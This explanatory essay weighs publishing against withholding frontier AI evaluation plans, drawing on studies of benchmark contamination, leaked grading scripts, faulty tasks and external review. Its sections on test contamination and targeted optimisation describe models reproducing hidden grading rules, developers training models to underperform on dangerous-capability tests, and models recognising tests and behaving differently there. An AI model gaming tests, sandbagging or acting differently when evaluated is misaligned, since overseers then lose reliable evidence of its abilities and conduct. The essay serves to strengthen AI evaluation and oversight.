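# Publishing or withholding agreed evaluation plans for frontier AI models

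## What an evaluation plan contains and from whom it can be kept

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI system at or near the limit of what such systems can do. Before a company releases one, it usually tests whether the model could help someone carry out a serious attack, or do serious harm by itself. It often also lets outsiders test the model, such as specialist firms and nonprofits, or a testing institute, which is a government body that evaluates AI models. An evaluation plan is the document in which the developer and these reviewers agree, before testing starts, what they will test, how, who will do it and what follows from each result. Publishing some of the plan would help people check the developer's conduct, but some details could spoil the test if they got out. Its writers therefore have to decide how much to publish, and people disagree about how much they should.

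The main reason to agree on tests before a model is finished is that evaluators may have little time with it afterwards. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators had about a week with each of Anthropic's 2025 models Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, most evaluations should get at least 20 business days. With three weeks or less, evaluators usually cannot invent a test, build the software it needs or rerun one that failed. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before February 2025 by what is now the British government's AI Security Institute, describes approving both the experiments and a draft of the report before receiving the model. The institute calls this preregistration, the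 scientific term for filing a study's method before seeing any results. Preregistration also prevents anyone from adjusting a test to fit its results, because there are none yet. For *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026), researchers filed a full protocol on March 25, 2026, with a rule for which future models would count, and then ran it on six models released afterwards.

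Evaluation results can be used in a larger document, the safety case. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, define it as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It needs an objective (in their sketch, a yearly chance below one in ten million of an event that kills 1,000 people or more), arguments that the system meets the objective, evidence for those arguments, and a scope within which they apply. The developer writes the case, someone else reviews it, and a board or a regulator decides. An evaluation plan is narrower and is written earlier, to set out how some of the evidence will be produced. In older industries, engineers begin the safety case when they begin the system. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, complain that developers mostly write AI safety cases after the model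 exists, to argue that tests found nothing wrong with it. Agreeing an evaluation plan in advance partly answers that complaint, but the plan covers only the tests, not how the model is made. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that developers give a regulator their evaluation plans before a large training run begins. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, of September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), with full safety cases as an aspiration.

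### The parts of a plan

In an invented example, a developer agrees with a testing institute on a cyberattack evaluation of 200 tasks, three months before it plans to release a model. If the model solves 50% or more of the tasks, the developer will delay the release. The example's structure follows *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), which sets out step by step how a developer could argue that a model is too weak at hacking to be dangerous.

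| Part | What the parties settle | In the invented plan |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Who could do what harm, and to whom | A person without technical training uses the model to break into a power company's control systems |
| Claim | The statement that the results will support or refute | The model cannot raise such a person to the level of a trainee security specialist |
| Method and effort | How testers run the model and how hard they try to draw out its abilities | The model works with hacking tools and without its usual safeguards, after two weeks of tuning on practice tasks |
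| Test content | The tasks, their answers and the grading scripts | 200 tasks |
| Scoring | What counts as success and how single results add up | The share of tasks solved |
| Threshold | The result that requires action | 50%, or 100 tasks |
| Consequences | The action | The developer delays release until it has added safeguards and the institute has tested again |
| Testers | Who runs the test and who supplies access | The institute runs it on the developer's servers |
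| Dates | When each step happens | Agreement three months before release, testing in the last 20 business days |

Each row depends on the ones above it. Goemans and colleagues define a risk by its attacker, method of attack and target, then look for tasks that predict success in the real attack. They use capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player must find a string of characters hidden in a computer system, so that a script can mark the results. To set the threshold, testers would ideally give the same tasks to novices and to trainee specialists who have only internet search, and choose a score that separates the two groups. However, volunteers may not try as hard as criminals do, so a threshold such as 50% is less reliable than it looks.

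The testers' effort matters as much as the tasks. A model that fails with a plain prompt may succeed with better tools or further training, so a low score means little unless the reader knows how hard the testers tried. Nobody can settle this part of the plan completely in advance. The AI Security Institute preregisters its guidelines for tuning but leaves the final prompts and settings open, because its staff work those out once they have the model. They tune on separate tasks from the scored ones, because tuning on the test itself would overstate the model's ability.

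Consequences tend to be looser than the word "threshold" suggests. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Anthropic's policy at the time. A model kept its existing safeguards if tests put it "sufficiently below" a threshold, as judged by the chief executive and one designated officer. The company could still release a model past the threshold with stronger safeguards. In the invented plan, someone would have to decide whether 98 tasks out of 200 is sufficiently below 100. A policy like Anthropic's, usually called a safety framework, covers all of a company's frontier models, while an evaluation plan covers one model and its numbers may not appear in the framework.

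*Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, separates test design from test content, which is the most useful division for deciding what to publish. Test design covers what a test should measure, its method, and the evidence that it measures what it should. Test content is the questions or tasks, with their answers and grading scripts. The invented plan's design would include the statement that the tasks measure skill at finding and exploiting flaws in control systems, along with the study of novices and trainees that supports this statement. Its content is the 200 tasks with their hidden strings and scripts. Truong and colleagues also count the formula that turns single answers into a score as content, since a developer who has the formula can optimize for it.

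The threshold, the consequences, the testers and the dates are terms of an agreement, so they fit neither heading. Truong and colleagues would hide scoring thresholds along with the questions, but a threshold that can delay a release is hard to hide from the developer, who has to agree to it.

### Four audiences

To withhold part of a plan is to withhold it from somebody, and the reasons differ with the audience.

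The developer can do the most with test content, because it chooses the model's training data. It also tends to receive the content by default. Testers who reach a model through the developer's own interface send the developer every question, as Truong and colleagues point out, and the developer could log them. The AI Security Institute therefore wants developers to guarantee that they will not log test questions.

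The public includes customers, journalists and independent researchers. Few of them have a use for 200 hacking tasks, but anyone who knows the threshold and the consequences can see whether the company kept its word.

People who would misuse the material are a third audience, and they may find other parts of a plan more valuable than the tasks. Charnock and colleagues warn that full transcripts of an evaluation can reveal facts about particular pathogens or weak points in a model's safeguards. The AI Security Institute's staff note that working out a risk in detail often requires highly sensitive information about how harm could be caused and who might cause it. The first row of the table could therefore be the most dangerous one in a real plan.

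A plan can also be kept from future models. Developers train models on text from the web, so a task published today may end up in a future model's training data, even if that model's developer had no part in the plan. Test content in training data is called contamination, and a contaminated score partly reflects recall.

Publishing a plan makes it available to all four audiences. A confidential copy for the developer reaches only one of them, but that one trains the model. Suppose the invented plan, including its tasks, is in a folder that only the developer and the institute can open. This keeps the plan off the web and away from the public and attackers, but the only protection against training on the test is the developer's word.

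Access to the tasks before the test can make a model's score too low or too high. In a test for dangerous abilities, the developer hopes for a low score. Say the finished model can solve 110 of the 200 tasks, or 55%, which would delay the release. A developer who had the tasks could train the model to fail 20 of them. It would then score 90, or 45%, and be released on time, but it would still be as able as before to help an attacker with a different problem. Recall of leaked solutions raises the score. Say a weaker model can solve 45% of such tasks, but the solutions to 40 of the 200 have ended up in its training data. It gets those 40 right, along with 45% of the other 160, which is 72. Its score is then 112, or 56%, which delays the release over an ability the model does not have. This can happen by accident, for example if an engineer copies the folder to the wrong place.

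A held-out set is test content that the testers keep from both the developer and the public so that nobody can train a model on it. If the institute writes the 200 tasks and shows the developer only the design, the developer can no longer train for individual tasks, and the solutions cannot leak from its files into its training data. The developer can still train for the kind of task the design describes. The set also stays held out only as long as nobody on the developer's side records the questions as they come in.

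### The dispute

How much of an evaluation plan should be public depends partly on how fast published tests lose their value and how often unpublished plans hide mistakes or broken promises. Truong and colleagues want the design to be public and the content private, and they describe one camp that favors more disclosure than they do and another that favors less.

Supporters of full publication argue that any hidden part of a plan favours whoever has seen it. Suppose the invented model solves 102 tasks, and the institute then discards eight of those as faulty. That leaves 94 out of 192, or 49%, and the release goes ahead. The eight tasks may have been faulty, but an outsider who has neither the tasks nor the rule for discarding them cannot check. Bias can also enter before testing, because evaluators under commercial pressure may choose tasks that the model does badly on, a weakness that Goemans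 and colleagues list in their own template. Publication lets outsiders look for such problems. For *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), six people spent about a day a week for three months reviewing a safety case that Google DeepMind had published. They had little contact with the company, but they raised new concerns that affect what the case can support. They say publication made the work possible, and they ask developers to give reviewers the full evaluation design, the thresholds and an account of how the developer chose them. The reporting standard in *Evaluation Cards* (2026) calls for a publicly verifiable record of the design, or a timestamped equivalent, from before evaluators build the test. Supporters of full publication would deal with contamination by continuing to write new tests.

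The other camp replies that nobody can take a published task back. Models can memorise almost without limit, and public tests have already lost value this way. A score is useful only if it predicts how a model will do on problems it has not seen, so one that measures recall is misleading even if anyone can reproduce it. Writing new tests is slow, because 200 new tasks also need new evidence of how people do on them, and the AI Security Institute's staff say that human studies take too long to cover every domain. If a task contains a working method of attack, replacing it does not remove the copies already in circulation. Publishing the design is also risky, because a developer can train a model towards it, and the institute itself hopes to earn trust in its results without revealing its full methodology. People in this camp accept that outsiders will have to take more on trust. They point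 to high-stakes examinations, where boards tightly control questions and marking, yet universities and employers still use the results.

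## Judging the cost of publication: how released tests lose their value

Publishing a test can weaken it in four ways. Its content may end up in the data for pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from a huge collection taken largely from the web. The content may also enter later training, when the developer shows the model worked examples and rewards it for completing tasks. A developer can also train the model on tasks that resemble the test without using its content, which is called targeted optimisation. Finally, descriptions of the test, or transcripts of models taking it, may help later models tell a test from ordinary use, an ability called test recognition. The evidence is strongest for pretraining and weakest for test recognition.

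Most of the evidence on how released tests lose their value comes from benchmarks, the standard public tests that researchers use to compare models. Few benchmarks measure dangerous capabilities, but they contain the same kinds of material as the test content of an evaluation plan, and many have been public for years.

### Test content in pretraining data

A test can enter training data most simply when a web crawler copies its files. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) names blog posts, teaching materials and solution write-ups as other sources, which may reword a problem but keep its structure. Developers often filter their data by searching for runs of words that match a known test, so a paraphrase can get past the filter.

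*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) reports a search for leaked tests in four base models, meaning models that have only been pretrained. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples from a benchmark, followed by a new question. Testing software normally stops a model once it has answered, but the researchers let it continue to a length limit. Base models then tend to produce more questions in the same format. A model not trained on the test would have to make these up, so the researchers compared the generated questions with the rest of the test. They did this for 20 benchmarks.

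They counted an item as leaked only if the model reproduced the complete question, all the answer options or accompanying text, and the reference answer. They ignored differences in capitalization and spacing, but did not count paraphrases or different programs that solved the same problem. The item did not appear in the input, so a full match is hard to explain unless the model had trained on it.

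| Base model | HumanEval leaked | OpenBookQA leaked | GSM8K leaked | Average score, 20 benchmarks | Average with leaked items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 0% | 0.8% | 77.95 | 76.48 |
| Hy3-preview (Tencent) | 6.7% | 0% | 5.1% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 (Xiaomi) | 73.8% | 0% | 4.4% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash (Baidu) | 96.3% | 85.4% | 80.1% | 85.17 | 68.55 |

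After answering one problem from HumanEval, a 2021 set of 164 short programming problems, the ERNIE model wrote out the next four in order, including the misspelling "examble" in one of them. In a run on OpenBookQA, a test of basic science, 14 of the next 15 questions it wrote matched the test completely. The order suggests that the training data included a copy of the test file, because scattered quotations on web pages would not preserve that order. The same model reproduced 34.6% of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

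The last column of the table shows the results when every leaked item counts as wrong but stays in the total. ERNIE drops from first place to last. This correction is severe, because a model may well be able to solve a problem that it has also memorised. ERNIE's GSM8K score falls from 91 to 17, while the three models with few leaked GSM8K items score between 72 and 85 on the same problems. ERNIE could probably solve more than 17% of them without memorisation. The reversed ranking therefore shows that ERNIE's lead depends on leaked items, but not that ERNIE is the weakest of the four.

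The correction also lowers the scores of models that have not trained on the test items. WinoGrande, one of the 20 benchmarks, consists of pairs of sentences that differ by a word, so a model that sees one sentence can write the other without having trained on it. The correction counts 13–14% of WinoGrande as leaked for all four models. The researchers warn that these matches are not evidence of leakage, yet the matches account for over a third of the small drops in DeepSeek's and Hy3's scores.

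The matching rule can also miss leaks. HumanEval+ reuses the HumanEval questions with stricter grading, and its reference solutions can differ from the originals. ERNIE reproduced 98.8% of the HumanEval+ questions, but only 6.1% count as leaked because the solution had to match too. A low percentage in the table therefore does not rule out a leak.

For a decision about publication, the contrast between 96% and 9% matters more than either number, because HumanEval was equally public for all four developers. Publication made a leak possible, but how much of the test a model absorbed depended on how its developer collected and filtered data. The study does not show whether anyone at Baidu included the tests deliberately. An institute that publishes its tasks cannot choose which developers will download them, so it has to allow for careless ones.

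Keeping a test secret does not help if its answers were already public. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI released in August 2024, has this weakness. Each task asks the model to fix a real bug reported in an open-source project, and the programmers' own fix was already on the web. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company used GPT-5 to question its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every task. GPT-5 had the task, the correct fix and the grading tests, and it had 15 turns to get details out of the model it was questioning. A judge model rated how much specific information each reply contained. Because GPT-5 could have given the answer away in its questions, a second judge checked the strongest cases for that, and OpenAI's staff read the cases it published.

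All three models reproduced material they should not have had. GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix for one task from a fragment of its description. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function changed by another fix and reproduced the programmer's comment word for word. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash gave details of the description and the fix, including line numbers. OpenAI had first become suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its staff considered almost impossible. The grading tests for one of these tasks required a parameter that the task description did not mention, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had information from the software's release notes.

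OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended that others do the same. But it did not report how many tasks were contaminated, so how much of the best score at the time, 80.9%, came from recall cannot be known from the study. The study is also better evidence against building tests from public material than against publishing finished tests, because a model could have learned these fixes from the projects themselves even if nobody had turned them into a test. The same questioning found fewer and milder cases of contamination on SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI recommended instead, and no model reproduced a complete fix.

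A model with web access can also look up a published test while taking it, even if the test was not in its training data. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes between search results that reveal which benchmark a question comes from, pages that repeat the question, and pages that give the answer. Testers can prevent this by cutting off web access, unless they want to measure an ability that depends on it.

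### Grading rules the model was never given

Terminal-Bench 4.0 tests agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools. The agent works on a computer's command line, and scripts then check the result. The agent does not see those scripts while it works, but developers can read them because the project distributes its tasks and evaluation software online.

In November 2026, Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker of R40 Research reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, stated rules from these scripts as if they were part of its instructions. It did so in 23.3% of its attempts, while its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did. When the researchers edited a task to contradict such a rule, K3.1 Pro kept following the old rule.

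*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* summarises these results and includes a replication. Both models attempted 63 tasks once each, and an automatic judge looked for cases where a model stated a grading rule that appeared neither in its instructions nor in anything it had read while working. This happened on nine tasks (14.3%) for K3.1 Pro and one (1.6%) for K3. The researchers also wrote the start of each model's reasoning so that the model would continue by listing the instructions it had received. K3.1 Pro's list included a hidden rule on 34 of 66 tasks (51.5%), and K3's did on six (9.1%).

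One task is to write a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale, and its instructions don't specify how high or low the voices may go. K3.1 Pro listed the limits that the grading script uses for all four voices. In another task, measuring radioactivity in food, it considered an extra correction that made physical sense but rejected it on the grounds that its instructions prohibited it, though they did not. The answer it submitted fell within the range the script accepts.

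The model may have guessed correctly in some of these cases. Any harmony textbook gives usual ranges for voices, for example, and a model that has to list its instructions may fill gaps with plausible ones. The K3 results roughly indicate how often such guesses and mistakes by the judge occur, and K3.1 Pro's rate was well above that in both settings. Guessing also doesn't explain well why the model would keep following a rule after the task had changed to contradict it. However, the replication provides little evidence about scores. The model stated a hidden rule on 14.3% of tasks, but it might have passed some of those tasks anyway.

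The comparison between the two models also suggests that the difference arose after pretraining, which they share because K3.1 Pro is K3 with further training (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). Moonshot states that the new model had substantially more reinforcement learning, across hundreds of kinds of task (cited in Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). The scripts, or texts about them, may have been among the training examples. Or the scripts may have served as the grader in reinforcement learning, and the model could have learned the rules by trial and error. The experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations.

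K3 came out in July 2026 and K3.1 Pro in October. The invented plan in the previous section also leaves three months between agreement and release. If the institute posted its 200 hacking tasks and their scripts on the day of the agreement, the tasks would probably be too late for the model's pretraining, but there would be time for them to enter later training.

### Practising for a known test

Targeted optimisation requires no test content, so the usual contamination checks miss it. *Tmax* (2026) describes a set of tasks for training command-line agents and reports that none of the task descriptions shares a run of 13 tokens (words or pieces of words) with those of Terminal-Bench 2.0, an earlier version of the same benchmark. The data was clean by that standard, but a developer could build tasks to imitate a particular test as closely as possible and still pass the same check.

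A test score becomes misleading when training raises it by more than it improves the skill being tested. Practice itself is fine, since a model that trains on command-line work gets better at it.

Gavin Lo and Justin Lo designed MaxxBench (October 2026) to expose such a gap. They took 89 tasks from DeepSWE, a benchmark of original programming tasks, changed the requirements or the starting code, and updated the solutions and grading tests to match. Some changes were as small as asking for lowercase filenames. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeats the comparison with two models. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 75.8% of the original tasks and 62.5% of the modified ones, a drop of 13.3 percentage points. Kimi K3.1 Pro fell by 15.8 points, from 83.8% to 68.0%.

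The researchers take this as a sign of overfitting, but the modified tasks may simply be harder. The replication did not control for that, for example by giving both versions to programmers, or to a model that predates DeepSWE, and measuring how far their scores fell. The two models lost similar amounts, as they would if the changes had only added difficulty. Even if added difficulty does not explain the whole drop, a model that had memorised the original solutions would show the same drop as one that had practised on imitations. The result does establish that a score of 84% on a published task set was a poor predictor of performance on close variants of the same tasks.

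LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* gives more informal evidence. The company ran Kimi K3 on its own biology benchmarks and found it about as good as Claude Opus 4.6, although its public coding scores were similar to those of much stronger models. Coding and biology are different subjects, so the gap in scores proves little by itself. But across 2,544 runs, K3 kept referring to a "grader", even where none existed, and much of its reasoning was about what the test's writer wanted. This focus on graders is what one would expect from a model trained heavily against them.

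On a test of dangerous abilities, the developer would train the model to score lower. According to Maier, Moonshot measured K3.1 Pro's ability to write working attacks on software and deliberately reduced it before releasing the model's weights. That makes the model safer if the ability itself has shrunk. If a developer trains against a published hacking test and then measures its success on the same test, nobody can tell whether the ability has shrunk or only the score. A held-out set of hacking tasks could show which has happened.

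### Test recognition

Models often recognise tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites a case in which an outside evaluator declined to say whether a frontier model was misaligned, because the model so often mentioned that it was in a test. The study also found that all six open models it examined distinguish tests from ordinary use somewhere in their internal processing, whether or not they write about it.

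Publishing tests could help models recognise later ones. Suppose an institute publishes a full transcript in which a model, working as an office assistant, finds evidence of fraud and has to decide what to do. Later models may train on the transcript, news articles about it and researchers' discussions of it. If one of them is then put in a similar office, the scene will resemble a lot of text about tests. A new scenario with different names would resemble that text too, so replacing the content may not help, although it does when models have memorised answers.

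There is little direct evidence that publishing a test makes models more likely to recognise it. A model may also recognise a test because the situation is too neat, the stakes are implausible, or it was trained in similar artificial settings. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* does not separate the effect of published descriptions from these other causes. Neither does *EvalDetectBench* (2026), which measures how easy it is to tell various tests from real use. It collects fresh transcripts from each model and has a model classify them. The current set contains 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from ordinary chats and coding work. The same method could compare published tests with unpublished ones of similar realism. A more decisive experiment would be to train two copies of a model, one of them without any text about a particular test, and compare how often each copy recognises that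 test.

Until someone does this, the concern that published descriptions will help models recognize tests is plausible but untested. It may be enough to justify withholding full transcripts, which show a test in the most detail, but it is a weak reason to withhold a one-page account of what a test measures.

### Public tests with little sign of damage

Some results look more reassuring. Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026), in *GIM*, present a benchmark of 820 new reasoning problems, 615 public and 205 private. They estimated the ability of 47 model configurations (22 models at various settings) separately on the public and private problems. The two sets of estimates agreed closely, with a correlation of about 0.97 and a median difference of 0.13 on a scale where the leaderboard spans roughly 3 units.

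Meta, where the authors work, kept all 820 problems private until after the tests behind the leaderboard, including the 615 that are now public. Its agreements with the companies that ran the models also ruled out training on the problems. The 0.97 therefore shows that the public and private parts measure the same thing, but it is not good evidence that publication does little harm, because none of the problems were public when the models trained. Comparing scores on the two parts is a good way to detect contamination later. If a future model does much better on the public part than on the private one, it has probably seen the public problems. Patel and colleagues plan to review any model for which the gap exceeds twice its standard error.

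The gap is a better indicator of contamination than the correlation, which can stay high while contamination spreads. If every developer trained on the public problems and every model's score rose by the same amount, neither the ranking of the models nor the correlation would change.

A study of mathematics tests comes closer to real counter-evidence. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, compared scores on two public tests: MATH-500, which is older than all the models in the comparison, and the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition. Only models released after the competition, in February 2025, could have trained on its problems. The researchers fitted the equation

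logit(AIME score) = α + β × logit(MATH-500 score) + γ × (1 if the model came out after the competition, otherwise 0)

where the logit of a score *p* is the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). If later models had trained on the AIME problems, they should do better on them than their MATH-500 scores predict, and γ should be positive. Across 90 models the estimate was positive, but a difference of that size could easily be chance (p = 0.15). As Zhang and colleagues say, modest contamination remains possible. The test is also likely to understate it. A model released in March 2025 counts as "after" although its developer had probably finished collecting data by February, and such models pull the estimate towards zero.

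One study finds 96% of a test in a model while another finds no clear effect, partly because the studies measure different things. An average over 90 models can look normal even if a few have memorised the whole test, and an institute needs to know about those few. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* examined models individually and found little wrong with two of its four.

Leakage also varies by test. None of the four base models reproduced a complete MATH-500 item with its answer, and ERNIE, which leaked nearly all of HumanEval, leaked less than 0.1% of SuperGPQA, a large science benchmark. Searches of training data also find less leakage than the worst cases suggest. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) reports a search for 13-word runs from 12 benchmarks in samples of up to a million documents from each of four pretraining collections. For nine of the benchmarks, fewer than 0.3%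 of items matched in any sample. But a sample of that size is a small part of a pretraining collection, and the search would miss a single copy of a test file elsewhere in the collection.

Estimates of contamination can depend as much on the detection method as on the model. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026) reports that older methods, which look for matching text, flagged all seven models in the study as contaminated with Flores, a translation benchmark. A newer statistical method flagged 1.2% of the combinations of model and language on Flores, but 67.9% on PAWS-X, a test of recognising paraphrases. Published tests don't all lose their value at the same rate, so an institute that needs one figure for planning would do better to assume that at least one developer will end up with the whole test in its training data.

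### Which way the error runs

Leaked answers raise a score, and what a higher score means depends on the test. In a test for dangerous abilities, it suggests more danger, so a leak can delay a release for no good reason, as in the previous section's example. This error is on the safe side, but once people know that a test has leaked, a developer can blame contamination for any high score, including a correct one, and the institute cannot refute that claim without a fresh set of tasks.

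In tests of behaviour, such as whether a model lies to its user, sabotages its work or helps with a crime, a higher score suggests less danger. OpenAI warns that exposure to coding tests in training can "silently inflate scores". The same mechanism ought to make a badly behaved model look good, although this is an inference that the coding studies did not test. Suppose a plan includes 100 scenarios and requires the release to be delayed if the model misbehaves in 10 or more. A model that misbehaves in 16% of unfamiliar situations should fail. But if 50 of the scenarios were in its training data with the approved responses, and it repeats those responses, it misbehaves only in 16% of the other 50, which is eight. It therefore passes, even though users will mostly put it in situations that it has not memorised.

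Contamination could also make a model look worse on a behaviour test than it would in ordinary use. If the published material consists of transcripts in which earlier models misbehaved, a new model might imitate them. A developer can make this less likely by filtering its training data for approved responses.

Test recognition is harder to correct for than leaked answers, because it can affect all 100 scenarios. A held-out set corrects for memorised responses, but a model that recognises the set as a test may still behave better on it than elsewhere.

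A developer can deliberately train a model to behave well in known scenarios and fail known hacking tasks, which makes the model look safer on both kinds of test. Accidental contamination makes a model look more dangerous than it is on hacking tests, but safer than it is on behaviour tests. Secrecy is therefore more important for protecting the validity of behaviour scenarios than of hacking tasks, even though hacking tasks may contain more dangerous information.

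### The cost of publishing each part of a plan

Publishing test content does more damage than publishing any other part of an evaluation plan, and grading scripts count as test content. The Terminal-Bench results suggest that releasing the scripts alone, even to show that marking is fair, would reveal much of what a model needs to pass. Example tasks are safer if an institute writes them for publication and never uses them for scoring.

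The damage depends on when the institute publishes its 200 tasks. If it releases them after testing the model, that result remains valid, but the next model will need new tasks. Each GIM problem took about 11 hours of expert work, including review. At that rate, 200 new tasks would take 2,200 hours, roughly one person's working year, and hacking tasks that need a simulated control system could take longer. If the institute releases the tasks three months before the test, it risks making the current result unreliable as well.

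Publishing only the design of a test does less damage, but a developer can still practise for a known format. The developer being tested often has to know the design to agree to the plan, so publication mainly lets other developers practise too. The institute can limit the damage by publishing less detail. A statement that the test covers flaws in industrial control systems gives a developer much less to imitate than a description of the software, the file layout and the form of a correct answer. The institute can also vary those features from one task to the next, so that practising for any one format helps little.

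Of the remaining parts, the account of the testers' methods needs the most care. Readers need to know that the testers spent two weeks tuning the model, and developers can't learn anything about the tasks from that figure. The exact prompts are riskier to publish, because they show what a model sees during the test and could help later models recognise it. A scoring formula is worth withholding only if it rewards particular features of an answer. If the score is simply the share of tasks solved, knowing the formula doesn't help a developer raise it without getting the model to solve more tasks.

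Publishing the threshold, the consequences, the testers and the dates does little or nothing to weaken a test. A model does not solve more hacking tasks because its training data said that a score of 50% delays release. The developer could aim just below that score, but it knows the threshold even if the plan is withheld. Publishing the risk and the claim does not reveal answers either, though their details might help an attacker.

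## Judging the cost of secrecy: faulty tests, conflicts of interest and unchecked promises

When an evaluation plan is secret, outsiders cannot check its tests for mistakes, find out who influenced the tests, or compare the developer's promises with its conduct. How much this matters depends on how often they would find a problem, which is hard to estimate because faults in secret tests usually stay secret. Most known cases come from published benchmarks, and one comes from a private benchmark whose makers had to explain themselves publicly.

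### Faulty tasks

Before releasing SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 tasks from an older benchmark, with three engineers to a task, and kept 500. In February 2026, in the article that reported contamination in SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI described a second audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task independently, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The auditors found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

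In 49 of the 82 faulty tasks, the grading tests require a detail that the task does not ask for. For example, the tests for a program that draws diagrams of Python code load a function named "get_annotation". The description never mentions this function, so a correct solution fails if it does the same job under another name. In another 26 tasks, the tests check for more than the description covers. For one of these, the original programmers had fixed three bugs at once, and the tests check all three although the description mentions only one. The other seven tasks had various faults.

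OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports a later audit of SWE-bench Pro, estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken, and withdraws the company's earlier recommendation to use it. An automatic filter picked out suspicious tasks, which engineers and AI agents then reviewed separately. The agents could run the code, and a researcher made the final judgement in their review.

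| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the test | 500 | 731 (public part) |
| Tasks examined closely | 138 | 286 |
| Engineers per task | At least six | Five |
| Faulty tasks, according to the engineers | 82 | 249 |
| Faulty tasks, according to the agents and researcher | – | 200 |
| Faulty share of the whole test | 16.4% | 34.1% or 27.4% |

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 struggled with. Even the 16.4% is a minimum, because the audit did not cover the other 362 tasks. An audit of failures also tends to miss tests that are too lenient, since models pass those. The SWE-bench Pro audit did find lenient tests, and they must affect the scores. The best pass rate on the public tasks is 80.3%, so if 30% of the tasks are broken, the broken tasks that the leading model passes make up at least a tenth of the benchmark. It may be passing them with incomplete solutions,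 or by guessing or remembering requirements that the description leaves out.

OpenAI, itself a developer, was able to carry out both audits because the tasks were open. Readers can compare its examples with the published tasks, and a rival could repeat the whole exercise, though this would be expensive because having six engineers review each of 138 tasks means more than 800 separate reviews.

OpenAI also had a reason to look for faulty tasks, because a developer wants a high score on a coding test and gains by finding tasks that reject correct answers. It gains by leaving such tasks alone when the test measures dangerous abilities. Suppose that 33 of the 200 hacking tasks in the invented plan, about the same share as in SWE-bench Verified, reject every correct solution. A model that can solve 55% of sound tasks then solves 92 of the other 167. It scores 46%, and the developer releases it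 on time. The developer has no reason to question the score, and if the tasks are secret, the only other people who could notice the fault are the staff of the institute that wrote them.

High fault rates also occur outside programming. *HLE-Verified* (2026) reports an audit of *Humanity's Last Exam*, a published set of difficult academic questions. The auditors accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. With the corrections, eight leading models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average. On items where the question or the answer had been wrong, they gained 30 to 40 points.

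The owners of a secret test can find faults too. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI keeps almost entirely private. In May 2026 Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later it released a new version. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, this version corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board, though the ranking of models stayed similar. The errors had therefore distorted comparisons between models much less than estimates of what they could do, and a threshold such as a 50% score depends on those estimates.

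Epoch needed about 19 months from announcing FrontierMath to fix these errors. But OpenAI's second audit of SWE-bench Verified, a public benchmark, came 18 months after the benchmark's release. Publication lets people look for faults but doesn't give them the time or money to do it. Even one of FrontierMath's few public sample problems contained an error until January 2026, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that several models had correctly solved the misstated version.

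Even if the institute published its tasks on the first day of the invented plan's three months, outsiders might well not find the 33 impossible ones in time to affect the release. Publishing the tasks after the test would give outsiders the same chance to find the faults without endangering the current result. AI may help people find faults sooner. OpenAI and Epoch both used models to search for them, and OpenAI says that models can now find problems that used to be too costly to look for at scale.

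### Unstated assumptions

Even if all 200 tasks work, a low score may not support the claim that the model is safe. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that regulators should make developers publish and justify the assumptions behind their tests. They name three for a model that already exists: the evaluators have considered every relevant way the model could cause harm, a model that fails the test tasks would also fail at the harmful tasks they stand in for, and the evaluators have drawn out the model's full abilities. A developer that uses today's results to judge future models must make further assumptions, for example that warning signs will appear early enough for someone to act before the dangerous ability arrives.

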